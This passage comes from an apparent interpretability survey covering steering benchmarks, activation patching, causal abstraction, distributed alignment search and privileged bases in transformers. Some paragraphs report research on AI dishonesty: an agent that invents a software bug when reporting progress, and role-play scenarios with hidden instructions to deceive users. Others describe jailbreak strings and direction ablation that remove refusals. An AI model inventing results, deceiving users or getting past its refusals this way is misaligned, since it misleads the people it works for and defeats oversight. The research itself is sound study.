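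Researchers want a graded response, in which a small dose has a small effect in the expected direction and the effect grows smoothly with the dose. A behaviour that appears only at an extreme dose could come from overlap, rescaling or damage. Even when the response is smooth, researchers need to measure damage as well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that larger doses made the model follow its instructions less well with every steering method tested. As the dose rose, the steered concept became steadily more prominent in later layers, but in earlier layers it became more prominent and then less.

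### Reading a concept and steering it

*AxBench* compares steering methods with each other and with simply asking the model to include a concept. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a published dictionary for two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and tried to get each concept into the answers to 10 unrelated instructions. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, used half of the instructions to pick the best one and reported its score on the other half.

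They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
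| Dictionary feature, by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A direction that detects a concept accurately may steer poorly. The probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the probe's direction is less than half as good for steering. A likely reason is that a probe can use anything that helps tell the two sets of texts apart, while the difference in means is the shift that accompanies the concept. Choosing the dictionary feature that best detects a concept greatly improves detection but does not improve steering.

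Prompting won easily, which matters a great deal for controlling a model but less for deciding whether features are causes. A prompt also works by changing internal states, presumably many at once and in combinations that are normal for the network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the weak result for dictionary features may partly reflect bad labels, since the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

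### Whether only the target changed

If steering along a direction labelled "refusal" also changes the political views a model expresses, the label is wrong or the direction mixes several concepts. *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls this problem entanglement and describes how interventions aimed at one safety behaviour often shift others. Goyal and Daumé test separately whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves related behaviours, and whether those related behaviours still hold when the inputs change. In their case study, the related behaviours are refusing too often and refusing when the model should.

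Steering can improve an overall score without working as intended. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social stereotypes suppressed the stereotyped answers, as intended, in models that had only had their initial training. In models with further training, the same method mainly suppressed unrelated answers. A measure that counts only how often the stereotyped answer beats the alternatives would show an improvement in both cases.

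Random directions of equal size are a useful control, because any push of that size might disrupt the model in the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude models described their own stream of consciousness in flat, mechanical language after researchers projected out the ten most active lens directions at each position in some of the middle layers. Perturbations of matched size left the language nearly unchanged. The same flattening occurred when the models described another person's experience, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news, so the effect was not limited to the models' reports about themselves.

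A stricter control uses another part of the same concept. The researchers split each unspoken intermediate into a small lens part and a remainder. They made the same split in a task where Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it, but this time rescaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the lens directions themselves and 5% for the remainder. In a related experiment, injecting the remainder at several times the strength still rarely made the model report the concept. Since both parts come from the same concept and have the same size, the difference is hard to attribute to the size of the intervention.

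### Effects predicted in advance

After steering, one can easily find some change in the output and describe it as what the feature does. The swap experiments avoid this because each swap has a specific right answer. In one, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in several prompts that ask different things about France. If the network uses one representation of the country for all of them, the same edit should produce China's capital in one prompt and its language or continent in others, and in this example it did. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

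Nearly half of the trials failed even at double strength. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept had been only weakly present in the unmodified run. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words swapped least reliably. To explain the number words' result, the researchers suggest that the network may calculate with small integers in some other way, or that the lens directions for number words may not line up with the representation it uses.

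If the model plans a rhyme in advance, changing the planned word should also affect the words that lead up to it. Sonnet 4.5 follows the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens shows "fight" before the model has started the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. An edit that only made the model more likely to say "light" should not have changed that earlier word.

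### What moved the output on ordinary runs

Making a model refuse to discuss yoga by steering along a direction shows that the direction can cause refusal, but not that the model uses it when refusing a harmful request unaided. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to distinguish these kinds of claims. If changing an activation changes refusals, that supports a claim about the intervention's effect on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak. Other claims concern a single past run, such as what change would have stopped a particular jailbreak. In a network, a researcher can often test such a claim by rerunning the prompt with the change, but the result covers only that prompt.

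Projecting out a direction is a better test of what ordinarily causes a behaviour than adding one, because it removes something the network produced itself. When Arditi and colleagues projected out the refusal direction, the models stopped refusing requests they would otherwise have refused. The models stayed coherent, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Arditi and colleagues also found that certain strings, which attackers append to harmful requests to get an answer, suppress this direction inside the network. In this case the feature's value and the behaviour change together without any edit to the activations. This fits the view that the direction contributes to ordinary refusals, although the strings presumably change other things too.

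Another test is to clamp a feature to its value in the unmodified run while changing something else, as the researchers did with the unspoken intermediates. When they held the lens directions at their original values in the naming experiment, the remainder's success rate fell from 5% to zero. The clamp adds no new content, so it tests whether an effect runs through a feature without setting that feature to an unusual value.

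Line length, like the Spanish passage, is a case where steering a representation can change a model's output even though the model doesn't use that representation in an ordinary run. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a passage with line breaks at a regular width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties left the line breaks where they were. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. Results were similar across 11 passages.

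The researchers also projected out the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this intervention cut accuracy from near perfect to near zero on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, but it barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, as one would expect if the removed directions represent steps that the model hasn't written down.

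The last of these experiments has the strongest design, because the change in behaviour came from training and the intervention came afterwards. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without asking. In 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up, and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had also become more prominent in the lens. When the researchers projected out 176 directions for words of this kind, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, which undid most of the improvement, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25.

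The same result was weaker on a second benchmark. In 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive the user, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and projecting out 63 directions raised it only to 0.23. Removing the same directions from the untrained model also raised its score, from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than those directions, and some of the rise after removing them may be unrelated to what the training added.

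## Causal abstraction: when a network counts as running an algorithm

Patching and steering test one internal state at a time. A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm usually covers several states and the order in which they affect one another, as when a model determines the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal description of a complicated system is accurate, and researchers use it to define what such a claim requires and to test it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions applications to weather patterns, human brains and epidemics. Neural networks are an easier case because researchers can measure and change every number inside them exactly.

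### An algorithm as a causal model

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes its example from a psychology task. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both, and "no" otherwise. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces should get "yes", while two different shapes followed by two identical faces should get "no". Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons and some other species have not.

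The obvious algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, two intermediate variables and an output:

- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 ("yes") if B1 = B2, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

Running the model means computing its variables in order. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its rule, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Setting B1 to 0 changes C to 1, even though A1 and A2 are still equal. An interchange intervention sets the variable to the value it takes on some other input. In a neural network, where the variables are units and the rules are weights, this is activation patching.

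### When two models match

Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the algorithm (the high-level model). To compare them, a researcher needs a function τ that turns a full state of the network into a full state of the algorithm, and a function ω that turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

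τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The left side is the state we get by intervening on the network, running it, and translating the result. The right side is the state we get by translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. The two states must be equal. An empty intervention counts too, so the two models must match on ordinary runs as well as on runs where something inside has been changed. The definition goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017.

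Constructive abstraction is a special case in which τ and ω are built by grouping the network's variables. Each variable of the algorithm gets one group, and any leftover variables are ignored. For each group, a function maps its members' values to a value of the matching high-level variable. Together these functions determine how states and interventions are translated, and H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation then holds. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any grouping of this kind amounts to dropping some variables, merging others, and merging some values of the resulting variables.

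One system can have several correct abstractions. One example is bubble sort, a procedure that sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Leaving out the individual comparisons gives a model of how the list looks after each pass. Merging the passes as well gives a model that goes straight from the unsorted list to the sorted one.

Suppose two interventions set the same group of units to different values, and both translate to B1 = 0. The right side of the equation is then the same for both, so the left side must be too. In an exact match, therefore, the choice of realizer makes no difference to anything the algorithm describes. Proportionality requires this of a good higher-level cause. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect the merging of values to an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything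 red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network of thirteen variables that solves the task: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Write ReLU(n) for n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer computes

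ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4), ReLU(x4 − x3)

If x1 and x2 are equal, the first two units are both 0. Otherwise one of them holds the size of the difference and the other is 0. Their sum is therefore a = |x1 − x2|, and the sum of the last two is b = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". With inputs of 0 or 1 there are four cases:

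| a | b | Before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The paper prints the last two output weights as +0.99, which must be a misprint. With a plus sign, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98, which means "no". The formula in *Causal Abstraction* for a larger network of the same design has the minus sign.

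To match the network with the algorithm, assign the first two hidden units to B1, which is 1 when they are equal, and the next two to B2 in the same way. The output unit goes with C, and the second hidden layer has no counterpart. An interchange on B1 then goes like this:

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 1, 0, 1). The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is 0.01, so the answer is "no".
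2. Run it on a source input that begins (1, 0). The first two hidden units are (1, 0).
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the first two hidden units with (1, 0). The layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), so a and b are both 1 and the output is 0, which means "yes".
4. Do the same to the algorithm. B1 was 1 on the base input and is 0 on the source input. Copying in the 0 makes B1 equal to B2, so C is 1, which also means "yes".

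A source that begins (0, 1) would put (0, 1) into the two units and lead to the same answer, as it should, since both states realize B1 = 0. The match depends on assigning both units to B1. If a researcher had assigned only the first, copying from this source would have replaced a 0 with a 0, and the network would still have answered "no" while the algorithm's answer changed to "yes".

The output depends only on a and b, and the table lists all their combinations, so every case can be checked. For the larger network, which takes three shapes as input, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that confirms the match on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 interchanges with one source input and all 531,441 with two. These checks all use hidden states that some input produces. Forcing more extreme values into the hidden units can break the match.

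### Scoring an imperfect match

Researchers don't expect a network trained on a complicated task to match a simple algorithm exactly. The usual measure of how closely they match is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the base and the source are always the same input, patching changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a perfect score for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. That is right only if the test covers every possible intervention, and researchers usually test a sample.

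The measure also needs a baseline. In the same-or-different task, copying B1 from a source input into a base input changes the algorithm's answer only if the two inputs differ on B1. If half of the tested pairs differ on B1, a patch that has no effect on the network still scores 50%.

Interchange accuracy is one version of approximate abstraction. In the general definition, the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two high-level states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this definition with a model that adds whole numbers and a cruder one that works only with multiples of ten. The crude model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5.

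A 2019 version of the definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest error instead, which here would be 10. The average and largest errors can differ a lot. GPT-2's name circuit, for example, did well on average but failed badly on the worst subsets of heads. An average is enough for many scientific purposes, but the worst case may matter more for safety. *Causal Abstraction* suggests that some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful interpretation while others do not.

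Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a similar hypothesis in the opposite way. An interchange test checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. If only sameness matters, for instance, swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) in the first two hidden units should change nothing. A hypothesis that treats every difference between inputs as relevant allows no swaps and passes automatically, so a good score means little unless the hypothesis treats many differences as irrelevant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count causal scrubbing as a special case of causal abstraction too.

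### Variables that no group of neurons holds

In the thirteen-variable network, each variable of the algorithm has its own units, because the designers built it that way. Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

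h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. The algorithm has one variable that stores p, another that stores q, and an output that is true if both are 1.

Suppose the researcher assigns h1 to the variable for p. On the base input (0, 1), h1 is −0.34 and h2 is 0.94. Copying the first variable from the source input (1, 1) should make the answer "true". But h1 is 0.60 on the source, and 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The hidden units are the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. Undoing the rotation makes the first coordinate exactly p. Copying that coordinate from the source and reapplying the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network answers "true". The algorithm describes the network correctly, and the first test failed because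 it used the wrong coordinates for the algorithm's variables.

Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such coordinates in networks where nobody knows the rotation in advance. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Record the layer's activation on a base input and on a source input.
3. Rotate both activations with a trial rotation.
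4. Copy the coordinates assigned to one variable from the source into the base, and leave the others alone.
5. Rotate back, let the network finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the matching interchange.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the two agree more often, and repeat on many pairs of inputs.

This search changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights and the algorithm fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as a form of activation patching in transformed coordinates, some of which hold activity that should not affect the behaviour. If a variable takes up a single dimension, the intervention clamps that dimension to the value the network produced on the source input, so the researcher does not have to choose a value.

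In the original method, researchers have to try different numbers of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a mask that the method learns along with the rotation. It applies the new method to the language model Alpaca, on a task about whether a price lies between two numbers.

A rotation's coordinates are at right angles, so setting one leaves the others unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues generalize this into two conditions that any set of separate features must meet. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting one feature twice must leave only the second value. Adding a steering vector fails the second condition, because two additions accumulate. Clamping meets the second condition but fails the first when the directions aren't at right angles. For example, starting from the activation (0, 0), clamping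 the direction (1, 0) to 1 and then the direction (0.6, 0.8) to 1 gives (1.24, 0.32), while the reverse order gives (1, 0.8).

For a few directions, a researcher can correct for the overlap, as Anthropic's researchers did in the spider swap. When there are more directions than numbers in the activation, no correction is possible, because fixing some of the amounts determines the rest. So if networks store more concepts than they have neurons, the concepts at a layer cannot all be separate variables in this sense, though a small selection of them can.

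### Results on trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on the same-or-different task. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the networks answered correctly even for objects that were not in the training data. The researchers then compared three algorithms. The first computes both equality relations, as above. The second computes only whether the first pair match and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer on every input, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them.

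The table gives the best interchange accuracies in the first layer. A patch with no effect would score about 0.5. In the two right-hand columns, variables are assigned to whole neurons, chosen either by searching through blocks of neighbouring neurons or by taking the assignment closest to the learned rotation.

| Algorithm | Learned rotation | Search over neurons | Closest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
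| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A researcher who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the networks don't use the equality relations. For the algorithm with both relations, even the learned rotation scored at most 0.67 in the second layer and about 0.5 in the third. Presumably the networks have by then combined the two relations and no longer represent them as separate variables.

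These scores call for caution because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the examples used to train the rotation. As with steering directions trained to have an effect, the method chooses the rotation because patches along it work, so a flexible enough search might succeed on a network that doesn't run the algorithm. To test this, the researchers applied the method to networks with random weights, which are right only half of the time. In small random networks, the search could not raise interchange accuracy above chance. When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, accuracy rose because there was more random structure to search through. The networks in the table had only 16 or 32 units per layer, so this probably doesn't explain their near-perfect scores. In a large language model, a high score is weak evidence that the model runs the algorithm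 unless researchers also run a control like this one.

A perfect score can also mislead about what the network has computed. A second experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018, further trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word to classify whether the first sentence makes the second true. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail that they are not playing instruments. The algorithm has two variables, whether the first word entails the second and whether there is a negation, and it reverses the answer if there is one. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, a rotation matched both variables with accuracy 1.00, compared with 0.51 for neurons.

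Nearly all of the part of the activation that had been matched with "the first word entails the second" could be split into one part for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side at this point. Copying both words from another input also copies their relation, so an interchange would give the same result if the network had stored only the relation. In the same-or-different networks, the part that carried the first equality relation did not contain the identity of the first object (accuracy of 0.50 to 0.51), which is much better evidence that those networks had computed an abstract relation.

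### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers of mind asked what makes a physical system run a computation long before anyone could test an answer on a network. Hilary Putnam and others first proposed that a system runs a computation if some mapping matches its sequence of states to the computation's. Putnam and John Searle later argued that this makes running a computation trivial, because almost any object goes through enough states for such a mapping to exist.

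David Chalmers answered in 1996 by requiring more structure. He treated the states of a computation as having several components. On his account, a physical system implements the computation if it divides into parts that correspond to the components, and the causal relations among those parts mirror the rules by which the components change. These rules also cover transitions that never happen, so matching one actual sequence of states is not enough.

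Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the idea that implementing a computation means mirroring its causal structure, and use causal abstraction to define mirroring. They let the researcher first translate the system into new variables using an alignment map, a function that loses no information, such as the rotation by 20 degrees. On their account, a system L implements an algorithm H if H is a constructive abstraction of L under some suitable alignment map. Without this translation, the trained same-or-different networks would not count as running the algorithm, because no division into groups of neurons matched it.

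Strictly, the definition relates two causal models. Applying it to a brain first requires describing the brain as a causal model, which is a large part of the difficulty. A neural network already comes with such a description.

Causal abstraction, like a single patch, doesn't answer the exclusion argument. Geiger, Harding and Icard start from an interventionist view of causal explanation and don't defend it against rivals. A successful test is still stronger evidence than a single patch that a variable is a step the network uses, because it checks the variable's inputs, effects and relation to the other variables together.

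Whether a network counts as running an algorithm depends on which alignment maps are suitable. Suppose a second circuit for the same task has a variable D1 that records whether the first pair match, and a variable D2 that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, and D1 affects nothing. Suppose also that B1 is defined as D1, and B2 as 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise. On every input, B2 is then 1 exactly when the second pair match. Since D1 and D2 can be recovered from B1 and B2, this is a legitimate alignment map, and under it the circuit implements the original algorithm. But to set B1 to 1, the researcher has to fix D1 at 1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that depends only on the second pair.

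Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept this circuit as an implementation of the algorithm, because the map still lets someone control it exactly as the algorithm specifies. They recognise the intuition, which many people would share, that the circuit doesn't really compute the answer from two separate comparisons. They also accept the general consequence, proved in 2025, that with no limit on alignment maps, nearly any network implements any algorithm that solves its task.

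Most interpretability work allows only linear maps such as rotations. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are a known case where these maps are not enough. They store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, so no rotation can separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, though this may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

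When a network implements an algorithm only approximately, it can be unclear whether its deviations are errors. Suppose a network behaves like the same-or-different algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. By that algorithm the network misrepresents the pair, but a slightly more complicated algorithm, with the mistake written into its rule for B2, would match the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no mistake. If representation requires the possibility of misrepresentation, calling the hidden state a representation of sameness means preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest this preference might be justified because the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error to correct, or because the simpler algorithm may be a better guide to new cases.

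They also use the second reason to distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve a version with up and down arrows, once able to tell the arrows apart. Failure would show that the original test had picked out something narrower than that algorithm. Similarly, a network that judges whether a price falls within a range should be able to do so whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that locating causal variables with linear maps helps to predict how a model will do on such variants, including some where other prediction methods fail.

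## What realizes a feature when neurons are not a special basis

The exclusion argument compares a feature with a lower-level state that is supposed to be the actual cause. In a neural network, that state would most obviously be the activation, written as a list of numbers. But a rotation can turn one list into another without losing information, as it did for the two hidden units that compute "p and q". Anyone who calls the first list the real lower level and the second a redescription needs a reason for choosing the first.

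### One change or two

Suppose two hidden units have values h1 and h2, and the feature is f = (h1 + h2)/√2, the component of their joint activation along the direction halfway between the two units' axes. The component along the perpendicular direction is g = (h2 − h1)/√2. The pairs (f, g) and (h1, h2) describe the same activation in coordinate systems rotated 45 degrees from each other, so either pair determines the other.

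| | h1 | h2 | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise f to √2 and hold g | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Raise h1 to 1 and hold h2 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Moving f from 0 to √2 changes both h1 and h2 in the first description, but only f in the second. Changing h1 alone changes one variable in the first description and both f and g in the second. If we take h1 and h2 as the base, f is a higher-level variable that supervenes on them, and the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all realize f = √2. If we take f and g as the base instead, h1 is the higher-level variable with several realizers.

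A later layer's computation can be written in terms of either the units or f and g. If the next layer computes 3h1 + h2, it also computes 2.83f − 1.41g, which is the same number. So a philosopher could apply Kim's argument to f, with the units as realizers, or to h1, with f and g as realizers. Unless something singles out one pair of axes, the two applications are equally good.

### Where the architecture singles out coordinates

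A basis is a set of axes for describing activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special. Its main example is an activation function. ReLU, for instance, acts on each unit separately. If the two units hold (1, −1), ReLU turns this into (1, 0). In the rotated coordinates the same state is f = 0 and g = −1.41, and applying ReLU to those gives (0, 0), which is also (0, 0) for the units. The results differ, so ReLU depends on which axes it acts along. This is a good reason to treat h1 and h2 as the base in a layer of this kind, since the next operation takes them one at a time.

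The residual stream has no such step. Each part of a transformer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices of weights. We can therefore rotate the stream and put the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, and the network will compute the same function with different coordinates. This is not quite exact in many models, because the rescaling step before each part also subtracts the average coordinate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues mostly reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, so they would not call a coordinate of the residual stream a neuron. There is as much reason to include the "spider" direction in the base as there is to include coordinate number 512.

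A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with it. A ReLU layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, but many of its neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

### Trained residual streams have special coordinates anyway

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, each large feature should instead be spread thinly across all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values.

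They needed a test that did not require a cutoff for "extreme" values, so they used kurtosis, which measures how often a set of numbers contains values far from its average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a bell curve, and so do those of a weighted sum of many such directions, so an activation with no special axes should have a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of their activations was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation.

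The rescaling step was one possible cause of the outliers, because it treats coordinates separately. The researchers replaced it with a version that works the same way along any axes, and the outliers remained. Another possible cause was rounding, since computers store numbers with limited precision. To test this, the researchers trained a model that rotated the stream every time a layer read or wrote it, so that the layers computed in one basis and communicated in another. The model performed as well as the original, and the outliers appeared in the basis where the layers computed but not in the one that carried information between them. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared, so the layers seem to produce them jointly by sharing a set of axes.

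That left Adam, the usual training procedure, as the possible cause. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. On the first step, this reduces each gradient to roughly its sign. Suppose the gradients for two weights, one writing to h1 and the other to h2, are 3 and 1. Gradient descent steps along (3, 1) in any basis. Adam steps along (1, 1) if it works in the units' coordinates. In the rotated coordinates the gradients are 2.83 and −1.41, so Adam steps along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) when rotated back. The axes used to store the weights therefore affect the course of training. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that explanation by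 elimination.

Later experiments support them. Caples and Neuhaus's *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With gradient descent it stayed near that value, though training took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured a kurtosis of about 140 with Adam and between 3 and 5 with gradient descent in a 130-million-parameter model. With a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them, kurtosis fell to 3.0, the bell-curve value, with almost no loss of performance. However, those models also had a modified attention mechanism and a simplified rescaling step. Restoring ordinary attention raised kurtosis to 323 even with the rotated Adam, and restoring the standard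 rescaling step brought it back to 188. Adam may therefore be one of several sufficient sources of high kurtosis.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tests how the optimizer affects attention heads. A head's attention scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so applying the same rotation to both leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by such rotations. Under Adam, the two models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56%. Under plain gradient descent, they stayed identical up to rounding error.

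These results concern how a network came to have its weights, and they don't show that the trained network uses the special coordinates as units. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated their finished model and adjusted every matrix to match, its error hardly changed. So training can make a coordinate stand out statistically even though later layers respond to it as they would to any other direction. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates correspond to nothing meaningful in the input, because the same coordinates are outliers whatever the text, but Caples and Neuhaus report early signs that dictionary features line up with them. For the exclusion argument, the choice of base should depend on what the finished network does with its states, and by that criterion the residual stream still has no preferred axes.

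### Why features are not just rotated neurons

If we can choose the axes freely, a defender of features can reply to Kim by rotating the activation until each feature is a coordinate. The features are then the base, nothing lower at that layer excludes them, and the neurons become the higher-level variables. This works for f and g, and it would work for a whole layer if the layer had no more features than dimensions and the features lay at right angles.

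Rotating the basis cannot give each feature its own perpendicular axis when the features are in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a neuron might respond to several features. The features may be at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, as in the "p and q" network, or the feature directions may themselves overlap. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so it cannot remove the overlap. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles, so if a network represents more features than that, some must overlap.

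Three features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, where each feature is either absent or has a positive value. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the activation's dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into 0, so a later layer can recover all three feature values exactly. If all three features are present equally, the vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present.

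The amount of a direction in the activation and the presence of a concept in the input are both called "features", but they can differ. The first always supervenes on the activation, but the second may not, because the all-present and none-present inputs share one activation. This doesn't avoid Kim's argument, because the supervenience premise fails only where the feature has no effect. Two inputs with the same activations at a layer get the same output, so a difference that doesn't reach the activations can't affect the output.

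Such collisions do little harm when features are rare enough that few occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. The network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were usually present, but stored more than two, with some overlap, when they were rare.

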